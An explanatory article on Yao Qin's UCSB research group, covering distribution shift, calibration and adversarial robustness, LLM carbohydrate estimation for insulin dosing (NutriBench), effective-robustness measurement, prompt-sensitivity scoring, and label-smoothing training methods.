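# Yao Qin's research on out-of-distribution generalization and trustworthy machine learning at UC Santa Barbara

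## What does Yao Qin require of a trustworthy model, and why does the group work on diabetes?

Yao Qin is a computer scientist who studies why neural networks fail on data unlike their training data, and why their confidence often doesn't indicate when they fail. Neural networks, which include image classifiers and chatbots, are programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Qin became an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at UC Santa Barbara (UCSB) in January 2023, after a doctorate at UC San Diego and three years at Google Research. Qin also still works at Google, as a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind according to a biography from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). Much of Qin's doctoral work dealt with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get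 them wrong.

Qin's website lists four doctoral students. Mehak Dhaliwal works on large language models and AI for diabetes, Andong Hua on the robustness of language models and multimodal models (which handle images as well as text), and Kenan Tang on AI for diabetes. Youngseok Yoon, co-advised by Haewon Jeong, works on fairness in generative models. These topics don't cover all of the students' work. For example, Tang's résumé (2025) also lists papers with Qin on image editing and translation, and one with Chenruo Liu and Qi Lei called *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*.

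### Three faults

The group set out its aims in *A Pathway to Trustworthy Foundation Models*, published in the department's 2023–24 newsletter, The ECE Current. Foundation models are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. The statement lists sensitivity to distribution shift, overconfidence and vulnerability to adversarial examples as faults that keep models from being trustworthy, but it does not formally define "trustworthy".

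Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. For example, an engineer might train a classifier on daytime photographs of cats and dogs, then install it in a camera that works at night. Researchers call data from the original source, here the daytime photographs, in-distribution (ID) and the night photographs out-of-distribution (OOD). A high score on new daytime photographs is weak evidence of how well the classifier will do at night.

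Shift creates two problems. OOD generalization means giving correct answers on the shifted data, so a model should still label a dark, grainy picture of a dog "dog". OOD detection means recognising that an input lies outside what the model was trained to handle. If a model trained to label cats and dogs gets a picture of a truck, neither label is right, and it should withhold the answer or ask a person to check it. The two goals can conflict, because generalization requires a model to ignore unfamiliar features and detection requires it to react to them. CAHSI's *Yao Qin*, a biography from an alliance of computing departments, lists both as research interests. The newsletter statement covers only the loss of performance under shift.

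Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers with 90% confidence, 90% of them are correct. If a classifier labels 100 photographs with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 points. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. One that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Qin's group points out in The ECE Current that standard training does not by itself make a model's confidence match its accuracy.

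Unlike a night photograph, an adversarial example is something an attacker has deliberately searched for. Small changes to the pixels of a dog picture can make a classifier label it "cat", even though it looks the same to a person. In 2019 Qin, Nicholas Carlini, Ian Goodfellow and others published a method for making barely noticeable changes to speech recordings so that a speech recogniser would transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker. The newsletter treats such attacks as a security problem because a human check may not catch them.

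The group proposes to work on robustness at every stage of development, starting with safe data collection and augmentation (adding altered copies of training examples). The next stage is efficient and robust training, followed by evaluation. The group's later work on evaluation covers effective robustness (OOD accuracy beyond what a model's ID accuracy would predict) and prompt sensitivity (change in a language model's measured performance when a question is reworded).

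### What "reliable" means, and which risks are in view

Qin also co-directs REAL AI, a UCSB initiative, with Haewon Jeong and Nina Miolane. The name originally stood for Reliable, Ethical, Accessible and Long-shot. Its founders described reliable AI as technology that can "consistently perform as expected" in a wide range of environments, which is close to requiring OOD generalization. They listed bias, privacy and accountability under "ethical", and none of these appears in the newsletter statement.

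The initiative has since become REAL AI for Science, and the letters now stand for Reliable, Efficient and ALigned. "Reliable" here means grounded in mathematics and known scientific laws, which depends on how the designers built the model. The old requirement was that a model perform consistently in new environments, which anyone can test. "Aligned" means that scientists take part in the design, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a model has acceptable goals. "ASI" in REAL AI's *Our Vision* stands for artificial scientific intelligence, not superintelligence.

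Qin was an invited speaker at the 2025 Trustworthy FMs Workshop at ICCV, a computer-vision conference. The workshop's organisers sought papers on topics including adversarial attacks, generalization, uncertainty and fairness. ADA Meeting News' *Symposium to examine AI's current and near future impact on diabetes tech* also listed Qin on the programme of an American Diabetes Association session.

The newsletter and the REAL AI statements describe risks from ordinary deployed systems. A model may encounter unfamiliar data, make overconfident predictions, treat some people unfairly, or be manipulated by an attacker. The texts don't mention catastrophic risk or AI regulation, so they don't show Qin's views on either.

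### Why insulin is a hard case

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it by injection or pump. Before a meal, a patient estimates the carbohydrate in it and divides by a personal ratio, often around 15 grams per unit of insulin, to get the dose. Suppose the meal contains 45 grams but an app estimates 75. The patient takes five units instead of three. If each unit lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the two extra units lower it by 100 mg/dL more than intended, which is nearly the full width of the safe range of 70 to 180 mg/dL.

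Overestimating carbohydrates can cause low blood glucose, which is the more immediate danger, but underestimating them is also harmful because it leaves glucose high. According to *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, an error of 10 g generally matters little, while one of about 20 g can significantly affect glucose after the meal. Closed-loop systems, in which a pump adjusts insulin from continuous glucose readings, also work less well after a bad carbohydrate count, according to *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting*.

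Distribution shift and overconfidence both matter a great deal in diabetes care, because food varies between countries, people describe it in different languages, and a patient may take insulin based on a wrong number that a model gave confidently. Adversarial attack plays almost no part in the group's diabetes papers. In the newsletter, the group said it would develop machine-learning models that recommend insulin doses, with safety and robustness as priorities. Its main publications since then deal with the inputs such a model would need.

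### NutriBench

The most developed part of the diabetes work is carbohydrate estimation. *NutriBench* (Hua, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced a set of 11,857 meal descriptions with known carbohydrate, protein, fat and calorie content. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to turn each record from dietary surveys into a sentence or two of everyday English, and one author checked the results against the records.

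The meals come from 11 countries, but most are American. The 5,532 American meals account for 11,064 of the descriptions, because each is described once in grams and once in household measures such as cups. The other ten countries contribute 793 descriptions in total, with only 18 from India. In April 2025 Hua and colleagues released a second version covering 24 countries. They had already opened a service that returns carbohydrate estimates by text message.

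For the original benchmark, Hua and colleagues tested how well twelve language models estimated carbohydrates alone. An estimate counted as correct if it fell within 7.5 g of the true value, which corresponds to half a unit of insulin at the usual ratio. The instructions told the models to answer −1 if they did not know. GPT-4o did best, with 66.82% of estimates correct and a mean error of 8.61 g when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It answered −1 less than 1% of the time. Hua and colleagues did not measure calibration, but a model that misses by more than half a unit on about a third of meals and almost never abstains has the practical problem that calibration is supposed to prevent.

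The worst errors would also be hard for a patient to spot by reading the model's reasoning. In 100 answers that were off by more than 50 g, GPT-4o split the meal into its parts correctly and did the arithmetic correctly every time, but it used a wrong carbohydrate value for at least one food.

GPT-4o's mean carbohydrate error ranged from 2.20 g on Nigerian meals to 15.12 g on Sri Lankan ones, and the authors call for training data with more varied diets. This is weak evidence of cultural bias because there were only 34 Sri Lankan meals, and countries with larger errors also tended to have more carbohydrate per meal, which raises errors in grams regardless of cuisine.

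The comparison with people also needs some care. Three professional nutritionists estimated carbohydrates for 72 American meals without looking anything up, and one of them later did the task with the usual reference tools.

| Share of estimates within 7.5 g | All meals | In grams | In household measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three nutritionists, no look-up | 42.45% | 39.47% | 45.45% |
| One nutritionist, with look-up | 59.72% | 73.68% | 44.12% |
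| GPT-4o, step-by-step reasoning | 60.56% | 63.16% | 57.58% |

Hua and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o surpassed the nutritionists in accuracy and speed, but the accuracy claim holds only for the closed-book round. With look-up, the percentages work out to 43 correct meals for each side, out of 72 for the nutritionist and 71 for GPT-4o. The speed claim holds, since the nutritionists averaged 43 minutes in the closed-book round and the models took a few minutes.

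The NutriBench paper then tests the estimates of GPT-4o and the three nutritionists in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, using 20 virtual patients, 70 meals and 44,800 six-hour runs. With GPT-4o's estimates, glucose stayed in the safe range 69.88% of the time and fell below it 4.18% of the time. With the nutritionists' estimates, it was in the safe range 66% to 67% of the time and below it 6.8% to 8.8% of the time. These results are encouraging for the model, but the meal descriptions in NutriBench state every portion, while real patients often have to guess how much is on the plate.

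These results are also from 2024, and models have changed since then. In *NutriMLLM* (2026), Yan, Wang and colleagues at Emory University ran GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on NutriBench and got unusable answers, meaning ones that were missing or implausibly high for real food, in only 0.1% to 0.8% of cases. The rate was more than 37% for a small open model of the kind that might run on a phone. A usable estimate can still be 30 g off for the meal in question.

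### Knowing which estimates to trust

In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) took up that problem at UCSB. They used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen-3 language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to reason their way to an estimate, with a reward that shrinks as the error grows. In one version, the reward is proportional to exp(−error²/200), with the error in grams, so an error of 7.5 g receives about three quarters of the maximum and an error of 30 g almost nothing. During training, a companion network called the critic learns to predict the reward. A critic is usually used only to help with training, but because the reward here depends on the error, its prediction also estimates how good the answer is, and the team kept it as a confidence score.

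They trained on English descriptions and then tested on Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic. The critic still separated good estimates from bad ones better than the models' stated confidence or word probabilities did, but the estimates themselves became much worse. For the larger model with the reward above, mean error rose from 10.42 g on the English test to 24.26 g, past the point at which errors start to affect patients. The meals differed as well as the language, so translation is not the whole cause. A score that picks out doubtful estimates is most useful in this situation. However, the team measured how well the score ranks answers, and a score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated.

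They also sent the nutrition models 500 requests unrelated to food. After conventional fine-tuning on worked examples, the 4-billion-parameter model replied with a carbohydrate estimate 73% of the time. After training with the reinforcement method and the same reward, it did so 7.6% of the time.

### MetaboNet, and the missing dosing model

A dosing model would also need records of how glucose responds to insulin. *MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) merges 21 existing datasets into a common format, covering 3,135 people and 1,228 patient-years of overlapping glucose and insulin readings. Miriam Wolff of the company Replica Health led the project, and Qin is one of five authors. One reason to pool the data is distribution shift, since a model that fits a few people may not fit others. Nearly half of the glucose-forecasting studies in a recent review used the OhioT1DM dataset,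 which contributes 12 people to MetaboNet.

The pooled records have gaps that matter for dosing. A zero in the carbohydrate column may mean that the person ate nothing or that nobody recorded the meal. According to *MetaboNet-Bench* (2026), a glucose-forecasting benchmark built on the collection, four of the trials in the public release, with 657 participants, have no carbohydrate data. Choosing a dose also requires predicting how glucose would respond to different doses, not just what it will do next. People tend to take more insulin when they eat more or when their glucose is already high, so patterns in past records may not show the insulin's effect. Wolff and colleagues warn that black-box models trained on such data do not necessarily capture causes.

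None of these papers presents the insulin recommendation model that the newsletter announced. Other work may be further along. The AMIA biography mentions research on exercise and closed-loop insulin delivery and describes Qin's diabetes work as "currently undergoing FDA clearance" (review by the US medical device regulator), but it does not name the product.

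## Do robustness tests measure what they claim to?

In the newsletter, the group called for comprehensive evaluation of models. An evaluation only helps if its scores measure robustness, and Qin has co-written papers on two cases where researchers seem to have misread the scores. In one, some image classifiers looked far more robust to distribution shift than others. In the other, language models looked very sensitive to small changes in wording.

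### Effective robustness

A model may have high accuracy on shifted data, the obvious test of OOD generalization, only because it is a better classifier in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. One gets 80% on the ordinary test and 75% on the shifted one, while the other gets 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points under the shift, compared with five for the first.

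Taori and colleagues tested 204 models built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on several shifted test sets very well. They defined effective robustness as a model's actual accuracy on a shifted test set minus its predicted accuracy, so a model that only matches the prediction scores zero.

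The prediction comes from a straight line, which researchers fit after converting each accuracy x to logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). The conversion stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The inverse function, expit, turns the result back into an accuracy:

predicted OOD accuracy = expit(w × logit(ID accuracy) + b)

The slope w and intercept b come from a set of baseline models. As an invented example, suppose w is 1, b is −0.5, and a model's ID accuracy is 75%. The logit of 0.75 is about 1.10. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.60, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 64.5% on the shifted images. If the model actually gets 70% of them right, its effective robustness is +5.5 points.

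Positive effective robustness doesn't by itself make a model useful. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial examples, scoring each on its worst answer among neighbouring video frames. The models' effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, but for ResNet-50, a common architecture, the training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. The models had lost so much ordinary accuracy that the line predicted even lower accuracy on those frames.

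### When models have different training data

The method assumes that all the models learned from the same kind of data as the ID test set. That stopped being true with CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP learns from images and their captions, and training gives each image a numerical representation close to that of its caption. To classify a new image, it compares the image with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet. CLIP models showed unprecedented effective robustness, but researchers had calculated it using ImageNet as the ID test set, even though CLIP's training data came from elsewhere.

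*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the ID test can reverse which models look more robust. Zhouxing Shi of UCLA led the project while working at Google, and Qin was one of seven authors. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using ImageNet-V2, a later reproduction of ImageNet's test set, as the OOD test. The YFCC models looked more robust when the ID test was ImageNet, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when it was held-out YFCC images.

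The contradiction arises because a model tends to do worse on an "ID" test that doesn't match its own training data. Its predicted OOD accuracy is then too low, and its actual accuracy looks like a bonus. Shi and colleagues' solution was to use one ID test set for each source of training data:

predicted OOD accuracy = expit(w₁ × logit(first ID accuracy) + w₂ × logit(second ID accuracy) + b)

Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. Suppose the model in the example above gets 85% on a second test set, drawn from the same source as its training data. With slopes of 0.5 each and the same intercept, the prediction rises to 71.4%. The same model, with the same 70% accuracy, now scores −1.4 instead of +5.5.

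Fitting this formula requires many models with different combinations of the two accuracies, so the team trained models on fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of the two datasets. One comparison involved LAION, a collection of images and text from the web. LAION has no class labels, so the team matched its captions to ImageNet class names and held out 20,400 images as a test set. The table shows effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over four OOD test sets.

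| Models | ImageNet as the only ID test | ImageNet and LAION as ID tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet (37) | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| Trained on LAION (14) | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| Trained on both (56) | 3.32 | 0.16 |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION (not used in the fit) | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The predictions also became much more accurate. On ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions such as paintings and sketches, R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) rose from 0.216 to 0.982. The average error fell from 9.23 points to 1.32.

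The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look, because adding a second predictor to a regression can't make its fit worse, and a regression pulls the average error towards zero. The OpenCLIP row is more convincing because it covers existing models that the team downloaded and left out of the fit. Most of their apparent advantage also disappeared, but on ImageNet-R they still had 7.49 points of effective robustness, down from 39.80. The average is only 1.30 because two of the other three test sets gave slightly negative scores. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models generally have no effective robustness gains, but the ImageNet-R result is an exception.

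A model with no effective robustness can still be very accurate on shifted data. The model in the invented example labels 70% of the OOD images correctly whichever formula is used. Another model might get 55% where the line predicts 50%, which gives it higher effective robustness even though it labels fewer images correctly. Effective robustness is useful for deciding whether a training method does more than raise general accuracy, but someone choosing a classifier for a night camera should mostly look at its accuracy on night photographs.

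### Does varied training data make models robust?

Before this work, the usual explanation for CLIP's robustness was its training data. Taori and colleagues had found that training on larger and more diverse datasets was the main thing that improved robustness, though not reliably. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points of effective robustness, while one trained on 300 million Google images scored −0.23. Alex Fang and colleagues then ruled out dataset size, the use of captions and the training objective as explanations, and argued in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the choice of training data.

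Fang and colleagues agree with Shi and colleagues that training data affects how well CLIP does on unusual images. Part of their disagreement is over what counts as robustness. Fang and colleagues call the improvement robustness because ImageNet accuracy does not predict it, while Shi and colleagues don't because accuracy on data similar to the model's training data does predict it. The second approach seems fairer for comparing models, since otherwise a model gets credit for robustness because its in-distribution accuracy was measured on the wrong data.

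However, the approach works only if the training data is known, and many developers keep theirs private. It also assumes that the ID test sets resemble each other more than they resemble the OOD ones. A model's training distribution can also be unclear, as with WiSE-FT, which averages a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. WiSE-FT models pretrained on LAION kept 4.68 points of effective robustness on average, and Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from this. They also don't recommend dropping the old measure for models with the same training data, because the two measures sometimes rank such models differently.

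A test set of sketches may also not be OOD for a model trained on images from all over the web. To investigate this, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of a 200-million-image version of LAION, or about 16 million images, were renditions such as sketches, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. CLIP did much worse on renditions when they trained it on natural images alone, so training on similar pictures accounted for much of its earlier success. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains renditions too, which may explain why LAION accuracy predicts ImageNet-R accuracy so well.

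Work since 2025 also suggests that overlap between training and test data matters, but that it doesn't explain everything. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) describes experiments that controlled which kinds of image CLIP trained on. More variety helped it recognise new classes in a new style, but it still did worse than a model that had trained on similar examples. Training on clip art and paintings helped a lot with sketches, while infographics and very quick drawings helped little or slightly hurt. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the standard benchmarks may be too easy for large models, possibly because the models' training data already covers the test domains.

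### Prompt sensitivity and rigid scoring

Language models have a similar measurement problem. Many researchers have reported high prompt sensitivity, meaning that scores shift when they reword the questions, but rewording can easily change what a question asks. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each. In one of their examples, the original question asks in which city the Blue and White Niles meet (Khartoum). The reworded version asks for the "geographical location", and they count "Sudan's confluence" as a failure. That is a poor answer, but the new question no longer asks for a city.

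*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examined how researchers score the answers, which is another possible source of error. Andong Hua and Kenan Tang led the study at UCSB, with Qin as a co-author. They tested seven models, including small open ones and versions of GPT and Gemini, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, but not the question itself.

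They first scored the answers with the rigid methods common in earlier studies. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the options, without reading a written answer. For questions about stories, they counted the words shared with the correct answer, so "fifty years" got only half marks when the reference was "50 years". They then used a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and the response, and used it to check whether the response matched the correct answer.

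On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the templates ranked the models in the same order. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means identical rankings. Each row uses the same models for both scoring methods. The last column comes from a separate human check of one model per benchmark.

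| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model judge | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

Most of these rows cover only four models, so swapping two adjacent models in a ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On MATH, the rule-based scorer can recognise equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the model judge's. The problem is therefore bad scoring rules, and using a model judge is only one way to fix it.

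A judge could also make results look stable by being too lenient. To check this, three UCSB undergraduates each graded 3,600 answers. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge barely changed the results. Results for two older models, Llama-2 and an early Mistral, were also much more stable when the judge graded them, so the effect isn't limited to newer models.

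### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their evidence supports this for average accuracy, but not for individual questions. On 24 of the 50 questions sampled from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer was right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. People graded these answers, so rigid scoring can't be the cause.

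Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under each of two templates, but only 45 are the same questions. Its accuracy is 60% both times, even though 15 answers changed from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right.

Agreement across 12 templates is a strict standard, since one odd result breaks it, but answers that are wrong every time also count as agreement. The 88% agreement on SimpleQA came from GPT-4.1-mini, which got only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right in a later study, so much of that agreement probably comes from consistently wrong answers.

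That later study, *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), is the best test so far of the group's conclusion. It reworded the questions themselves and tested 13 models on four benchmarks with free-form answers. Two automatic checks removed rewordings that changed the meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning. The models ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs does not explain the differences in their answers.

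Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points, which fits what Hua and colleagues found. But on up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wording and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result for each question, but its results still conflicted on about 30% of the questions. Some of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, which matters less than a switch from right to wrong. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, but none of the 13 models is a current frontier model.

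Faghih and colleagues also had models reword each question before answering it. This raised the share of SimpleQA questions answered correctly for six of seven models, but often because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%. The gain isn't worth it when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

Other studies also found that average accuracy can miss changes in individual answers. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording had no detectable effect on their accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026), prompts with similar accuracy differed widely in how often rewording changed their answers.

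Some of the evidence against Hua and colleagues is weaker. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, used a model judge to score responses to 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each, and the scores still varied across versions. However, some versions went beyond rewording by adding typing errors, ambiguity or unrelated text. Scores also varied less where their average was higher, partly because scores that average close to the maximum have little room to vary. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, reports that small changes of wording can alter medical advice, but the study used older models such as GPT-3.5 and included deliberately misleading prompts.

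Model judges can be sensitive to wording too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared pairs of responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. One judge preferred the same response under both sets on eight of ten questions, and the other did so on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can disagree with itself even when the instructions are identical. Hua and colleagues asked their judge only to check answers against a reference, which is usually easier than choosing the better of two responses. Their human check makes a serious error unlikely, although they did not test different wordings of the judge's instructions.

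Average accuracy under one sensible template is usually enough to compare models, provided the scoring is sound. It is much weaker evidence that a user can rely on a particular answer. A patient who describes the same meal in two ways needs the same carbohydrate estimate both times, and a good average over thousands of meals doesn't guarantee that.

### Do multimodal models learn from example images?

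Qin also contributed to a study of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt without further training. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Perform Multimodal In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2023) asked whether models that accept pictures learn anything from the pictures in those examples. Shuo Chen of LMU Munich and Siemens led the work, which appeared at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2025. Removing or blanking the example images barely affected performance, but replacing the example answers with random words reduced it almost to zero. Removing the picture from the actual question cut performance by up to half on visual questions and almost to zero on captioning.

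The models' design explains part of this. In the layer where text takes in visual information, each piece of text can access only the image just before it, so the final question can't draw directly on the earlier images. Qwen-VL doesn't use this design but showed a similar pattern, so training may matter as well.

Images did help in choosing examples, because similar pictures tend to come with relevant text. Chen and colleagues therefore shortlisted examples by image similarity and then ranked them by text similarity. With four examples, this raised the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo's accuracy on a visual reasoning test to 40.73%, from 36.32% with random examples. On another test, VQAv2, the method did slightly worse with this model than choosing by image alone. Baldassini, Shukor and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?*, independently found that models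 learn mostly from the text in the examples. They also found that choosing examples by image similarity did no better than taking the most common answer among those examples. Both groups mainly studied open models of the time, such as OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS, so the results may not hold for current ones.

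## Can training make models more robust and better calibrated?

Between 2020 and 2023, Qin and co-authors released six papers on training image models to be more robust to distribution shift or attack, or to give confidence that matches their accuracy. Qin did the earliest of this work at Google Research, before moving to UCSB. Most of the models are now old, so the results are more useful for comparing training methods than for judging current systems.

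### Overconfidence on easily attacked images

Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Suppose a classifier labels 60 photographs with 95% confidence and gets 54 right (90%), then labels 40 with 70% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 5 and 15 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9 points.

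*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020; presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021) linked this error to adversarial examples. For each test image, the team searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier switch its answer. They then sorted the images by the size of that change into ten equal groups. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, the classifiers were generally most overconfident on the images that were easiest to attack and were almost perfectly calibrated on the hardest. ImageNet showed the same trend, except that the most easily attacked group was fairly well calibrated.

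If a tiny change to an image can switch the model's prediction to another class, the image lies close to the boundary between the classes, where the model should be less confident. The team also trained the same network several times and found that predictions varied most for these images.

The team's remedy builds on label smoothing. Ordinary training sets a target of 100% for the correct class, which encourages overconfidence. Label smoothing takes a fraction ε of that target and spreads it evenly over all Z classes, so the correct class's target becomes 1 − ε + ε/Z. With ten classes and an ε of 0.1, the correct class gets 91% and each of the others gets 1%.

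Qin and colleagues sorted the training images into ten groups by how easy they were to attack, and gave each group its own ε. After each pass through the training data, they checked the model on a matching group of held-out images and adjusted the target for the correct class:

new target = old target − α × (confidence − accuracy)

The step size α is small. If the model was overconfident on easily attacked held-out images, the method lowered the targets for easily attacked training images. The team used the attacks only to sort the images, not to train the model. They called the method AR-AdaLS, for adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing.

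The table shows ECE in percentage points on CIFAR-100 and on a version with 17 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. Temperature scaling corrects a model after training by dividing its output scores by a single number chosen on held-out images.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| Label smoothing | 2.8 | 16.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3 | 14.0 |
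| AR-AdaLS, attacks computed once | 2.6 | 14.2 |
| AR-AdaLS, attacks updated during training | 2.3 | 13.2 |

On corrupted images, temperature scaling did about as well as the version of AR-AdaLS that takes less compute, and it needs no attacks. AR-AdaLS had a clearer lead over label smoothing on corrupted CIFAR-10, where ECE was 16.7 with standard training, 10.1 with label smoothing and 6.4 with AR-AdaLS. On corrupted ImageNet, the figures were 10.7, 8.1 and 6.9. The team left temperature scaling out of these two comparisons. Averaging the predictions of five standard models gave an ECE of 6.5 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on corrupted ImageNet, but it requires training and running all five.

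AR-AdaLS adds no computation once the model is in use. Attacking every training image does take a lot of computation, and the team did not try updating the attacks on ImageNet for that reason. The method also did not improve OOD generalization. Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 was about 52% with every method in the table.

### AutoLabel

Data augmentation raises a similar problem, because a distorted copy of a dog photograph usually keeps the label "dog" with 100% confidence, even if the distortion is so strong that a person would hesitate. *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoLabel, which adjusts the label's confidence to the amount of distortion. The team presented an early version at a 2021 ICML workshop.

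AutoLabel groups the altered training images by how strong the alteration is, then applies the same alterations to held-out images. If the model is overconfident on held-out images at a given strength, AutoLabel lowers the label confidence at that strength by α times the expected calibration error (ECE), and if the model is underconfident, it raises the label confidence by the same amount. The label confidence can't fall below the model's accuracy on those held-out images, so the label for a distorted but recognisable dog still gives most of its weight to "dog".

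One baseline was AugMix, which blends each image with a distorted copy of itself. On CIFAR-100, adding AutoLabel cut ECE from 4.5 to 1.8 on ordinary images and from 10.9 to 4.2 on corrupted ones. With standard label smoothing instead, ECE was 2.6 and 6.5. AutoLabel also raised accuracy by 0.8 points on ordinary images and 1.2 on corrupted ones.

The gains on ImageNet were small. ECE on corrupted images fell from 4.9 to 4.2, and accuracy rose from 46.1% to 46.5%. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's size leaves less room for improvement, and the benefit did grow when they trained on fewer images. According to the paper's appendix, the ICLR conference rejected an earlier version, partly over concerns about minor improvement over the baselines.

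AutoLabel needs extra computation because it checks the model repeatedly. With AugMix, it tests the model on 15 altered versions of the held-out set after every pass through the training data. On CIFAR-100, this adds 75,000 predictions to each pass over the 45,000 training images, although a prediction takes much less computation than a training step.

Later work supports the basic idea. In *Robust Classification by Coupling Data Mollification with Label Smoothing* (2025), Heinonen, Tran and colleagues also matched label confidence to the amount of noise or blur in an image. They report better robustness and uncertainty estimates on corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images, with negligible extra computation.

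### Training on scrambled images

AutoLabel assumes that an altered image still shows its original subject. *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, used alterations that destroy the subject. A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of small squares, called patches, and processes them as a sequence. The team scrambled images by shuffling the patches, rotating each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or covering the centre of the image with patches from its edges.

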